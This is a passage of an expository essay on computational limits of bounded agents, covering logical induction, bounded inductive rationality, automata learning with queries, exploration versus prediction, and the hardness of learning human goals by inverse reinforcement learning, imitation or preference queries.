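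Even an agent that comes as close to the ideal as its resources allow may do no better than guessing. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal model is useless if no ordinary computer can approximate it, so they require ideals to be at least limit computable. Solomonoff induction meets this requirement, but limit computability sets no bound on how long a good approximation takes. With the pseudorandom function, extra computing time barely helps until the agent has searched a large share of the keys. An agent that tests 10¹⁸ keys a second for a year has about a one in 10¹³ chance of finding the right one, and if it fails, it is still guessing.

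These results show that, if one-way functions exist, the Bayesian ideal does not describe bounded agents in general. It can still serve as a standard for judging predictions, but a bounded agent needs a different standard for deciding what to believe.

One candidate goal for a bounded agent is to predict as well as any other efficient algorithm. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) show, without any unproved assumption, that this is achievable in principle for sequences of bits. For any fixed accuracy, they construct a series of polynomial-time algorithms such that if any efficient algorithm can predict a source, some member of the series can too. They also prove that such prediction is possible exactly when an efficient program can compress the sequence block by block, using the earlier blocks, to nearly the shortest average length that its randomness allows. No efficient algorithm, including theirs,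 would do better than guessing on pseudorandom labels.

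## What standard of rationality can a bounded agent meet?

If no efficient algorithm can predict a bit, giving it even odds seems reasonable, but probability theory doesn't allow this when the agent could compute the bit in principle. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that can take either a sure payment of 0.6 or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Bayesian decision theory recommends computing the digit and then choosing. Most people would take the 0.6, because computing the digit is hopeless in practice: nobody seems to know how to guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

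The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is 1, then every statement implies that it is 1, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call the assumption that an agent meets this requirement logical omniscience.

The usual defence of these laws is that a bookmaker could otherwise sell the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. But to exploit even odds on a digit of π, the bookmaker has to know the digit. A weaker standard requires only that no efficient bookmaker can exploit the agent.

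### Prices that no fast trader can beat

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the agent's probabilities as prices. Each day, the agent sets a price for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50 percent. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs, keeps adding to a list of theorems.

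A trader is a program that, on each day n, takes the prices so far and outputs what to buy and sell, in time polynomial in n. It exploits the agent if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Without the limit on losses, a trader that kept betting at fair prices would sooner or later be $1,000 ahead by luck. A logical inductor is an agent that no such trader can exploit.

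Logical inductors learn patterns long before they can check them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. Whenever the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" costs less than 95 cents on day n, a trader can buy a share, wait until the deductive process has run the program, and collect more than 5 cents of profit. If this happened infinitely often, the trader would exploit the inductor. So for all large enough n, the inductor must price the nth sentence at 95 cents or more on day n, even if the sentence isn't proved until a million days later.

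Now let the nth sentence be "the 2ⁿth binary digit of π is 1". If the agent kept pricing these sentences at 60 cents, a trader could sell shares and earn an average of 10 cents on each. At 50 cents, a trader can only profit by predicting the digits better than chance. If that is infeasible, the price has to approach 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues give the decimal version, in which the agent's probability that a late digit is a 7 approaches 10 percent. The hardness results supply many more bits that are infeasible to predict better than chance. For example, a trader that kept profiting from even odds on the last bits of messages encrypted with ever longer RSA keys would have to break RSA.

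Even odds aren't rational forever, however, if the key has a fixed length. Suppose a known message and its ciphertext determine a 128-bit key, and the nth sentence is about the nth bit of a pseudorandom sequence that a cipher generates from this key. One possible trader is a program that happens to contain the key. It wins every bet at 50 cents, so a logical inductor must eventually stop offering that price. But the criterion doesn't limit how long this takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days, so its prices could be absurd for the first 10³⁸ days and it would still meet the criterion.

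The polynomial-time limit is also somewhat arbitrary. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, even exponential-time traders can't exploit a logical inductor's prices if we look at them only on certain, ever more widely spaced days.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by adding more traders to a pool each day and finding prices at which the pool as a whole has nothing to gain by trading. To ensure such prices exist, they require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence such as "my price is below 50 cents", by buying it when its price is below 50 cents and selling it when it isn't. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its computing time inefficiently and doesn't choose which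 questions to work on.

### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar idea to decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. For each one, it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives the actual reward, between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward.

The agent must satisfy two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have evidence against it from tests in which the agent followed the hypothesis's recommendations. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward in these tests minus the total it predicted, must fall without limit.

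In a repeated version of the bet on π, the agent chooses at each step t between a bet on the 2ᵗth binary digit of π and a sure payment xₜ that varies from step to step. The following hypotheses are enough to work out what it must do.

| Recommended option | Promised reward | Average change in the record per test | Can the agent keep rejecting it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | xₜ | 0 | No |
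| Digit | 0.49 | +0.01 | No |
| Digit | 0.60 | −0.10 | Yes |

Because of the first two hypotheses, the agent's estimate must eventually be at least xₜ and at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the estimate is at least the larger of xₜ and 1/2. By the first condition, the agent must also earn this much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can only earn that much by taking the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and the payment when xₜ is above 1/2, with at most rare exceptions. For example, it learns to take a sure payment of 0.6 rather than the digit.

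The theory also handles a problem in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it doesn't. An optimal agent that knew what it would choose would always prefer the option it wasn't going to choose. But the agent of Oesterheld and colleagues learns to take the certain 1/2, because a hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts 1/2 is always right, whereas the second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

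Again, the agent has no deadline. If the choices involve a pseudorandom sequence with a fixed key, some hypothesis contains the key and keeps every promise, so the agent must eventually do as well as that hypothesis promises, but this may take any amount of time. The theory also considers only the reward from the current choice, not its effect on later choices. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think any theory could determine in practice the odds at which to bet on a particular conjecture, or how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

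### A prior that leaves out secrets

Vanessa Kosoy wants guarantees about how fast an agent learns. Her learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory of agents as a foundation for AI alignment. She objects that logical induction has no useful learning rates and deals with beliefs rather than achieving goals. She keeps the Bayesian framework but replaces the prior over all programs with what she calls a frugal universal prior.

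This prior should give simpler hypotheses more weight and be rich enough to describe the real world. For each hypothesis, it must be feasible to find a nearly optimal plan, for instance in time polynomial in the lengths of the agent's history and of the hypothesis's description. An efficient learner should also have low regret, which is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start. (Kosoy asks for this only in environments without irreversible mistakes.)

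Solomonoff's prior with a time limit on the programs is rich and favours simplicity, but if one-way functions exist, no bounded agent can predict with it. Efficient methods exist for environments with few states, which the agent can see. But a world of 100 objects with ten possible states each has 10¹⁰⁰ states, so a usable prior needs a language that describes the world through its parts. Kosoy lists several candidates and thinks it plausible that deep learning already uses a prior of this kind. Nobody has yet shown that any candidate meets all the requirements.

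The hardness results show that a bounded agent's prior can't include every pseudorandom function with a hidden key and still guarantee fast learning. An agent with a suitable prior would treat the labels from such a function as coin flips.

Kearns and Valiant's theorem implies that even much simpler hypotheses can be too hard to learn. If the prior included all small DFAs as rules for labelling inputs that the agent only observes, an efficient agent with low regret could break RSA. So if RSA is secure, such an agent is possible only if the prior omits some small DFAs, the inputs are restricted, or the agent gets more information. For facts about computations, Kosoy suggests learning with queries, as in L*, because an agent can run a program on any input it chooses.

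Kosoy has also considered keeping the hypotheses with hidden keys and accepting regret that grows exponentially with the key's length. An agent would then have low regret in environments with short keys and almost no guarantee in those with long ones. She presents this as a bold conjecture. For the narrower task of predicting labels, however, Voitovych and colleagues have proved a bound with a similar exponential term.

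### Practising on simulated inputs

Their bound, for inputs from an unknown efficient process, depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules, which give the label 1 to numbers at or above some threshold and 0 to the rest, have d = 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0. Conjunctions on four bits have d = 4. They can give the inputs 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 any labels, because including a bit in the conjunction rejects, of these inputs, only the one in which that bit is 0. For example, "x₁ AND x₃" gives the labels 0, 1, 0 and 1.

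Thresholds are easy to learn when the inputs are independent. The learner is unsure only about numbers between the largest one with label 0 and the smallest one with label 1, and new inputs soon make this gap small. But the inputs may depend on each other. If the threshold is 1/3, a process could always choose the middle of the remaining gap, producing 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16, 11/32 and so on, so that the earlier labels never determine the next one.

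A simulator is a program that generates unlabeled sequences resembling the real inputs. The learner first draws N simulated inputs and lists every way the rules in the class can label them. There are at most about Nᵈ such labelings, far fewer than the 2ᴺ possible without that restriction. With 1,000 inputs, for example, thresholds allow only 1,001 labelings.

The learner then trains one predictor for each labeling. One labeling is correct, though the learner doesn't know which, and the predictor trained on it will be wrong on only about a fraction d/N of simulated inputs. With thresholds, that predictor errs only if an input falls into the same gap between neighbouring samples as the true threshold, which happens about once or twice in 1,000 inputs.

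As each real input arrives, the learner picks a predictor at random according to weights, and it lowers a predictor's weight whenever that predictor is wrong. The learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d log N in finding a good predictor among Nᵈ. If the simulator is exact and N equals the number of real inputs T, the total number of mistakes is at most proportional to d log T + d, which is about as good as with independent inputs.

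If the process is unknown, the learner can use the time-bounded universal distribution as a universal simulator. For a process with a program of K bits, it produces any sequence of inputs with at least about 1/(K² × 2ᴷ) of its true probability. Errors can therefore be at most about K² × 2ᴷ times as common on real inputs as on simulated ones. Up to a constant factor, this gives the earlier bound on the expected number of mistakes, with 2^(K + 2 log K) rewritten as K² × 2ᴷ:

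d log T + d × K² × 2ᴷ.

The first term comes from having to find the right predictor, and the second comes from not knowing the process. The process that converges to 1/3 has a short program, so its inputs appear among the simulated ones once T is well above K² × 2ᴷ. If the process converged to a threshold with 1,000 random bits, its program would need to contain those bits, and the bound would be useless. Even for K = 100, the second term is about 10³⁴ times d.

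The true rule must also lie in the class. If it doesn't, a learner that draws any finite number of simulated sequences may make more mistakes than the best rule in the class, by an amount proportional to T. Voitovych and colleagues prove this even for thresholds and with an exact simulator.

The running time, which is polynomial in Tᵈ, is another serious limit. With d = 10 and T = 1,000, Tᵈ is 10³⁰. Voitovych and colleagues show that no learner of this general type can avoid a cost exponential in d for every class. (Agents that can sample continuations of the real inputs avoid both this cost and the need for the true rule to lie in the class, but for the universal simulator, such sampling is infeasible if one-way functions exist.)

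The theorem therefore doesn't make small DFAs learnable in practice. A DFA with 64 states takes 832 bits to describe, so there are at most 2⁸³² of them. Labelling m inputs in every possible way takes 2ᵐ different rules, so the VC dimension of these DFAs can be as high as 832. The guarantee is also poor for conjunctions on 1,000 bits, which have d = 1,000, although the simple elimination method makes at most 1,001 mistakes on them, whatever the order of the inputs.

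### What each standard gives up

| Standard | What the agent achieves | What the standard gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | No efficient trader can exploit its beliefs | Deadlines, guidance on decisions |
| Bounded inductive rationality | It earns at least what efficient hypotheses reliably promise | Deadlines, later effects of a choice |
| Frugal universal prior (not yet found) | It learns efficiently in every environment that the prior includes, barring irreversible mistakes | Environments with long hidden keys, some very simple rules |
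| Learning with simulators | It makes few mistakes in the long run, whatever efficient process produces the inputs | Rules outside the class, classes with a large VC dimension |

If one-way functions exist, no bounded agent can learn every short, efficient rule by a polynomial deadline, because it would then also learn pseudorandom functions. Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality cover all efficiently computable patterns but set no deadline. Kosoy wants a deadline and so must restrict the patterns. Voitovych and colleagues restrict only the rule for the labels, but the number of inputs their learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the process's description.

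None of the proven results determines how an agent should value the single bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit. Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality constrain only infinite sequences of bets, so an agent could value this one bet at 0.9, turn down the sure 0.6 and still meet both standards. Under a prior that models remote digits of π as coin flips, the agent should take the 0.6. But we would choose that prior because we already believe that no efficient program can predict the digits, and nobody has proved this.

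## Can an agent get the queries it needs by acting?

Membership queries make small DFAs learnable, and an agent seems able to make these queries by acting. For example, a robot can find out what happens if it turns left twice by doing so and observing the result. If so, the hardness of learning from random examples would matter only to passive observers, except for classes that stay hard even with queries.

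L\* relies on being able to ask for the label of any string, on the automaton starting in the same state every time, and on seeing the correct label afterwards. An agent in the world may lack any of these. For example, Eve can write down any ciphertext, but she doesn't see its decryption under Alice's key.

### Finding the way without a reset

A robot usually has to start each experiment where the last one ended. Rivest and Schapire (1989) showed in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* that the robot can still learn a DFA if it has a homing sequence, which is a fixed series of actions whose outputs reveal the state the robot ends up in.

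Suppose the earlier DFA, which checks for an even number of a's and an even number of b's, outputs 1 in its accepting state and 0 in the other three. An agent that has lost track of the current state can do a and then b, and note the output before, between and after the two actions.

| State at the start | Outputs | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| even a's, even b's | 1, 0, 0 | odd a's, odd b's |
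| odd a's, even b's | 0, 1, 0 | even a's, odd b's |
| even a's, odd b's | 0, 0, 0 | odd a's, even b's |
| odd a's, odd b's | 0, 0, 1 | even a's, even b's |

Whenever the agent sees 0, 0, 0, it is in the same state as the last time it saw these outputs, though it doesn't have to know which state that is. It runs a separate copy of L\* for each series of outputs, so after 0, 0, 0 it carries out the next experiment for that series' copy. Then it does ab again. With n states there are at most n copies, so one of them finishes after at most about n times as many experiments as L\* needs with a reset.

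The agent can also discover the homing sequence as it goes. It starts with an empty sequence and looks only at the current output, where a 0 can mean any of three states. Eventually, action *a* leads to a 1 after one such 0 and to a 0 after another, so the agent adds *a* to its sequence. The outputs 0, 0 still leave two possible states. Action *b* tells them apart, so the agent adds *b*. Easwaran (2005) explains in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification* that n − 1 such extensions are always enough. Every DFA with n states has a homing sequence of at most (n − 1)² symbols, which is 3,969 for 64 states.

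### Replacing the teacher

Rivest and Schapire's agent still needs a teacher who supplies counterexamples. A PAC learner tests its hypotheses on random examples instead, but an agent on one long walk can't draw these examples because it is never reset. Ron and Rubinfeld (1997) knew of no natural definition of approximately correct learning for this case, so in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* they looked for ways to learn the DFA exactly.

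An agent can learn some DFAs without a teacher. The example is a permutation automaton, which means that each symbol takes different states to different states. All four series of outputs in the table differ, so the agent can use them as names for the states in which it started. Suppose it does ab twice and sees 0, 0, 0 and then 0, 1, 0. It learns that ab leads from the state named 000 to the state named 010. The next time it does ab and sees 0, 0, 0, it knows that it is in 010, so it can try a from there and then do ab again to find the name of the state that a led to. Rivest and Schapire proved that an agent can learn any permutation automaton without counterexamples.

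Ron and Rubinfeld replaced the teacher with a random walk. Their method depends on the cover time, the number of random steps that is enough to visit every state with probability at least 1/2, wherever the walk starts. A walk of seven cover times visits every state with a probability of more than 99 percent. If the agent puts all beginnings of this walk into the table of L\*, every state has a row, and the first consistent table gives the correct DFA. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and the cover time. (Guessing counterexamples at random wouldn't work. Rivest and Zuckerman constructed two different automata with small cover times that a random string almost never tells apart.)

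However, the cover time can be exponential. The DFA described earlier, which accepts only a single string, works like a combination lock, and an agent may have to try nearly every combination. A PAC learner can ignore that string if it is rare, but an agent has to find it if the reward is behind the lock.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Learning without a reset also requires that the agent can reach every state from every other, as Easwaran points out. Otherwise it may enter a part of the automaton it can never leave.

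Suppose an agent may pull one of two levers, once. One lever gives it a reward of 1 per day forever, and the other gives it a reward of −1 per day forever. If the agent can learn which is which only by pulling one, it will have high regret in at least one of the two possible worlds, however much computing time it has. This is why Kosoy asks for low regret only in environments without such traps.

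With traps, an agent can still try to be Bayes-optimal by choosing the plan with the highest expected reward under its prior. In *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy explains that without traps, an agent can approach this standard in polynomial time if its prior is an explicit list of Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP is an environment in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the agent's action. With traps, Kosoy says, finding the Bayes-optimal plan is NP-hard, even for a short list of small MDPs without randomness.

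A one-way corridor with switches shows why. The agent sets each switch up or down as it passes. Certain settings immediately open a door to a permanent reward. If no door opens by the end of the corridor, the agent falls into a pit. The agent considers three hypotheses equally likely.

| Hypothesis | Settings that open a door |
|---|---|
| A | Switch 1 up, or switch 2 up |
| B | Switch 1 down, or switch 3 up |
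| C | Switch 2 down, or switch 3 down |

The plan "up, down, up" works under all three hypotheses. But each hypothesis is a clause of a logical formula, and a plan that works under all of them is an assignment that satisfies the formula, so finding the best plan solves SAT. With 100 switches and 500 hypotheses, each hypothesis has only 102 states, but there are about 10³⁰ plans. The agent needs to solve this hard problem only because it can't walk back to the start and try again. If it could, two attempts would be enough, one with every switch up and one with every switch down, because each hypothesis accepts at least one switch being up or at least one being down.

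### Causes the agent doesn't see

An agent that can experiment safely may still miss what happens between its action and the result. Pressing a switch sends current through a wire and heats a filament before the light comes on, but the agent sees only the switch and the light. Michael (2007), in *On the Learnability of Causal Domains*, describes an environment by a list of yes-or-no properties and a set of causal laws, each of which changes one property when certain others hold. The agent sees the state before the laws take effect and the state after all changes have stopped, but none of the steps in between.

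Such laws can imitate a circuit. Each wire gets one property for "carries a 1" and one for "carries a 0", and each gate becomes a few laws. When the output is ready, further laws set all other properties to fixed values, so the final state reveals only the output. An agent that learned to predict final states would therefore have learned the circuit.

Michael combined this construction with Kharitonov's proof that formulas are hard to learn with queries. If factoring Blum integers is hard, no efficient agent can learn to judge whether a proposed final state is correct noticeably better than by guessing. This is true even if each law has at most two conditions and the number of hidden steps grows only logarithmically with the number of properties.

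Experiments don't remove the difficulty. Michael lets the agent set only some of the properties, so it can choose the circuit's inputs but can't interfere with the wires inside. He argues that an agent able to bring about any state would presumably know the causal laws already.

If the agent saw every step, though, these laws would be easy to learn. With N properties and at most two conditions per law, there are only about 4N³ possible laws. The agent could start by believing all of them and drop each law that an observed step contradicts. Michael also notes that his results concern the worst case, and that real environments may be more favourable.

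### Exploration can be harder than prediction

In all these cases, the difficulty could still come from prediction. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, asked whether acting well can be hard even when prediction is comparatively easy.

They studied block MDPs, in which an agent sees detailed observations, such as camera images, but only a small hidden state affects what happens next. Each observation determines the hidden state through an unknown decoding rule from a known class. In the prediction problem, the learner receives observations with noisy labels that depend only on the hidden state, and must predict the average label for new observations. In the exploration problem, the agent acts in short episodes and must find policies that reach every hidden state nearly as often as possible. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

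In a simplified version of their construction, each episode has two steps. The hidden state is a random bit b. The agent picks an action a, which is 0 or 1, and the next hidden state is b + a modulo 2. To reach state 0 every time, the agent has to choose a = b, so it must work out b from its observation. The observation consists of a random string u, an encryption of b, and one more bit. That bit is the sum modulo 2 of b, a secret parity function of u, and a noise bit that is 1 slightly less than half the time, say 49 percent. Anyone who finds the secret parity function can decrypt b.

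Both the predictor and the explorer can look for the secret by adding up bits so that b cancels out. This leaves an equation about the secret parity function that is wrong almost half the time. Suppose the predictor's labels match b 75 percent of the time.

| Task | Bits to add | Wrong equations |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The observation's last bit and its label | 49.5% |
| Exploration | The last bits of both observations and the action | 49.98% |

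The explorer has no labels, so it can only compare one noisy observation with another, which combines their noise. If the noise is 1 with probability 1/2 − δ, the predictor's advantage over chance is proportional to δ and the explorer's to δ². Golowich and colleagues assume that the time to find a secret parity function grows faster than any power of 1/δ. Under that assumption, the explorer's problem is much harder than the predictor's.

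In this small example, random actions already reach each state half the time. The full proof uses longer episodes, in which random actions rarely reach some of the states. It shows that for every constant C, there are block MDPs in which exploration takes longer than prediction by a factor of at least

(H × A × S × log |Φ|)ᶜ,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, A the number of actions, S the number of hidden states and |Φ| the number of possible decoding rules. (The exponent is C.) So no single polynomial bounds the extra cost of exploring. The theorem has a restriction, though. The prediction problem includes only data that an agent could have collected in these environments.

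Golowich and colleagues also considered an agent that is given a prediction subroutine. Assuming that sufficiently secure pseudorandom permutations (pseudorandom functions that the key holder can invert) exist, they constructed environments in which such an agent still can't efficiently learn to earn a high reward unless the subroutine is almost perfectly accurate. The agent has nothing useful to ask the subroutine in these environments. In the two-step example, for instance, state 0 follows either action half the time, so always taking action 0 yields the same kind of data as always taking action 1, and the agent can't use its choice of action as a label.

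### Going back to an earlier observation

If the agent could return repeatedly to the same first observation, the bit b would stay fixed while the agent varied its action a. Since the next hidden state is b + a, the action would label the second observation correctly each time, except that 0 and 1 might be swapped throughout. Only 49 percent of the equations would then be wrong, instead of 49.98 percent.

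*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) proved that this kind of reset helps in every block MDP. An agent that can return to earlier observations can explore efficiently if it can solve the ordinary prediction problem. It explores by learning to predict which earlier observation and action led to a given new observation.

Without such resets, the agent needs to predict labels that depend on the hidden states behind two observations. For example, it can learn to tell real pairs of successive observations from pairs whose observations come from different episodes. Under a mild condition on the decoding rules, Rohatgi and Foster showed that efficient exploration is possible exactly when this harder kind of prediction can be done efficiently. For low-rank MDPs, a broader class of environments, they found cryptographic evidence that the counterpart of ordinary prediction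 isn't enough even with resets.

Some environments are easier, and Golowich and colleagues list three cases in which prediction is all an agent needs. If an episode has only one step, the agent can try everything by acting at random. If the hidden state changes without randomness, the agent can explore with fixed sequences of actions. And if someone has already collected data that cover all the hidden states, the agent doesn't have to explore.

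Acting helps most, then, when an agent can repeat an experiment from the same starting point, reach the states that matter and recover from its mistakes. Software often allows all of this, because an agent can restart a program and run it on any input in a sandbox. A doctor comparing two drugs can't return a patient to the state they were in before taking the first drug.

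## Can an AI learn human goals by watching or by asking?

An AI that acts for people has to know what they want, and nobody can write that down in full. Most proposals for aligning AI with human goals therefore have it learn them from people. It can watch someone act and infer the goal, copy the person's behaviour without inferring a goal, or ask people to judge particular cases. Developers of language models often ask people to choose between answers and train the model on those choices.

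*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this practice, drawn from earlier work by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that aligning models with data about preferences is a sound way to make them safe. The last assumption is true only if a learner with limited computing time can find what it needs in the data.

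### What behaviour leaves open

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function from the agent's actions. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using human demonstrations to learn what each value means in a given domain and how different people rank the values.

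Some obstacles to learning goals from behaviour have nothing to do with computing time. A reward function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites a proof by Amin and colleagues that a learner can identify a fully rational person's reward function if it can design the tasks the person faces. But people aren't fully rational, so an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm needs an account of how actions relate to rewards, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a behavioural model.

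An AI can't get this model just by watching people. Someone who always takes the apple and leaves the cake may prefer apples and choose well, or prefer cake and always choose badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observations alone can't show which explanation is right. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help enough, because some wrong explanations are about as simple as the true one and would lead to very bad decisions.

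Even if the learner has a correct behavioural model and the data determine the goal, finding the goal may take too much computation.

### A goal of one bit

In Kosoy's *IRL is hard*, a Teacher knows the goal, and a Student watches the Teacher and later has to take over. The Student knows everything about the goal except one bit, α. Each episode has four main steps.

1. The environment creates two pairs of keys and publishes the two public keys.
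2. The Teacher picks two random messages, encrypts one with each key, and posts the ciphertexts.
3. The environment decrypts the messages and posts a selection of bit positions for each. A message's parity is that of its selected bits, so the message 1011 with positions 2 and 3 has parity 1.
4. The Teacher reveals one of the messages. It gets one point for revealing it correctly and a second point if the message's parity equals α.

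The environment has access to α and flips a coin before it selects the positions. On heads, exactly one of the two messages has parity α. On tails, neither does. The Teacher reveals the matching message if there is one, and otherwise picks one at random.

| α | Coin | Parity of the revealed message | Parity of the other message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Tails | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Heads | 1 | 0 |
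| 1 | Tails | 0 | 0 |

Whatever α is, the revealed parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the Student learns nothing about α from it. The other parity is always the opposite of α. A Student that could decrypt the other message would know the goal after one episode. But Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that predicting the parity of randomly selected bits of an encrypted message is essentially as hard as decrypting it.

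More episodes don't help. Suppose an efficient Student could always recover α from 1,000 episodes. We can produce such episodes because we can choose the messages. We replace the unrevealed parities with random bits, one episode at a time. After 1,000 replacements, the episodes contain no information about α, and the Student is right only half the time. Its success rate has fallen by 50 percentage points, so at least one replacement lowered it by at least 0.05 points. We could use this difference to predict the parity of a message we can't decrypt, which would break the encryption.

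The full game also has an Adversary, who tries to guess a parity of the two ciphertexts and which message the Teacher will reveal on tails. The Teacher loses a point for each correct guess, so it has to make these choices at random and can't use them to signal α to the Student. With these penalties, the Teacher averages 3/4 of a point per episode, while a Student that takes over for one episode and guesses α averages 3/8.

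Commenters on Kosoy's post objected that such a hostile environment has little bearing on learning human preferences, and that computational hardness rarely stops anyone in practice unless someone created it deliberately, as in cryptography. Kosoy replied that critics should define a natural class of environments that excludes such cases but still allows other agents as complex as the learner. She expects IRL to recover only part of the goal in a typical complex environment. Neither side has proved its view of typical environments.

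The game also requires that the Student can't experiment unnoticed. A Student in control knows both messages, so on tails it sees two equal parities and can infer that α is the opposite. To prevent this, Kosoy lets the environment detect when the Student is in control and make every coin come up heads. If the environment can't detect who is in control, the Student needs only two episodes on average to learn α. Kosoy thinks such secret switching could give good guarantees in arbitrary environments, and gives the example of a Twitter account that either the human or the AI controls. The post only sketches how this might work.

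Kosoy's proof also assumes that secure public-key encryption exists, a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* raises the possibility that any method that lets strangers agree on a secret in public also lets an eavesdropper find it. In that case, one-way functions would still be enough for a similar result, but the environment would need far more computing power than the Student.

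### Copying a person

An AI that copies a person doesn't need to know why the person acts as they do. In *Learning to Impersonate*, Naor and Rothblum studied when such copying is possible. Alice and Bob share a secret that helps Alice tell Bob from impostors. Eve knows Bob's program but not the secret or his coin flips. After watching him for a while, she must produce a next message that Alice would believe came from Bob. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distribution of Eve's message must be within ε of the one Alice expects.

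With unlimited computing time, Eve can always succeed. Before each message, she checks whether nearly all secrets that fit the conversation so far give nearly the same prediction for it. If they do, she can stop and imitate Bob using one of these secrets. If they don't, she will, on average, learn something about the secret from the message. This can't continue indefinitely, because the secret contains a limited amount of information. For a 128-bit secret and ε = δ = 0.1, Naor and Rothblum's bound is about 82 million messages. Eve can't decide in advance exactly how many messages to observe, because Bob might send the same greeting a thousand times before he first uses his secret.

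An efficient Eve can learn to imitate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions don't exist. (As with universal prediction, "one-way" here means hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths.) If one-way functions exist, Bob can use his secret as the seed of a pseudorandom generator and send a new block of its output each time. Alice can compute the next block, but to Eve it looks like coin flips. If one-way functions don't exist, Eve can imitate Bob with the method behind universal prediction, which doesn't require her to know his program.

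If one-way functions exist, no AI can learn to copy every efficient agent from observation. The hard cases in the proof resemble a bank customer who logs in with codes from a device, which the bank relies on nobody else being able to generate. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary human behaviour is equally hard to copy.

### Judgements as queries

An AI that asks a person "Is this acceptable?" is making a membership query. Testers who search for cases that a trained model gets wrong provide a rough substitute for equivalence queries. If a small DFA described which sequences of actions people accept, and people always answered correctly, an AI could learn their standard with L\*.

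Many people find it easier to compare two options than to grade one. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L\* to such comparisons. Its algorithm, REMAP, fills its table with unknowns instead of grades. If the possible grades are 0, 1 and 2, and the teacher prefers sequence *a* to sequence *b*, the grades of *a* and *b* could be 1 and 0, 2 and 0, or 2 and 1. If a third sequence falls between them, only 2 and 0 remain. Counterexamples come with their correct grades, which help determine the grades that comparisons leave open. REMAP needs only polynomially many queries, but it uses a satisfiability solver, which can be slow in the worst case.

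Human answers are often less reliable than this. In 1992, Lang and Baum tried to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by having people label images that an algorithm had constructed. A typical image was a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people gave very inconsistent answers. If each answer has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, the learner can ask 15 times and take the majority answer, which is wrong only about 0.4 percent of the time, but this doesn't help if people make the same mistake every time.

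A learner can still succeed when some questions get the same wrong answer every time they are asked. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) let an adversary choose which questions receive wrong answers. DFAs and decision trees stay learnable in time polynomial in the usual quantities and the total size of the list of wrongly answered questions, provided all counterexamples are correct. A correct counterexample that contradicts an earlier answer exposes the mistake.

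When an AI learns human goals, however, the people who answer its questions usually also check its model for errors. If they misjudge a whole category of cases, they won't report the model's errors there. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) models this with a hidden set of situations in which feedback is misleading. Two worlds can then require different behaviour but produce such similar feedback that the learner can't tell them apart with a limited number of queries. The learner can avoid this problem if it can find out which situations are affected. People who say "I don't know" provide some of this information. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* shows that learning is still possible when judges abstain on hard questions until they have seen enough cases, but it takes more queries.

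### Questions beyond the judge

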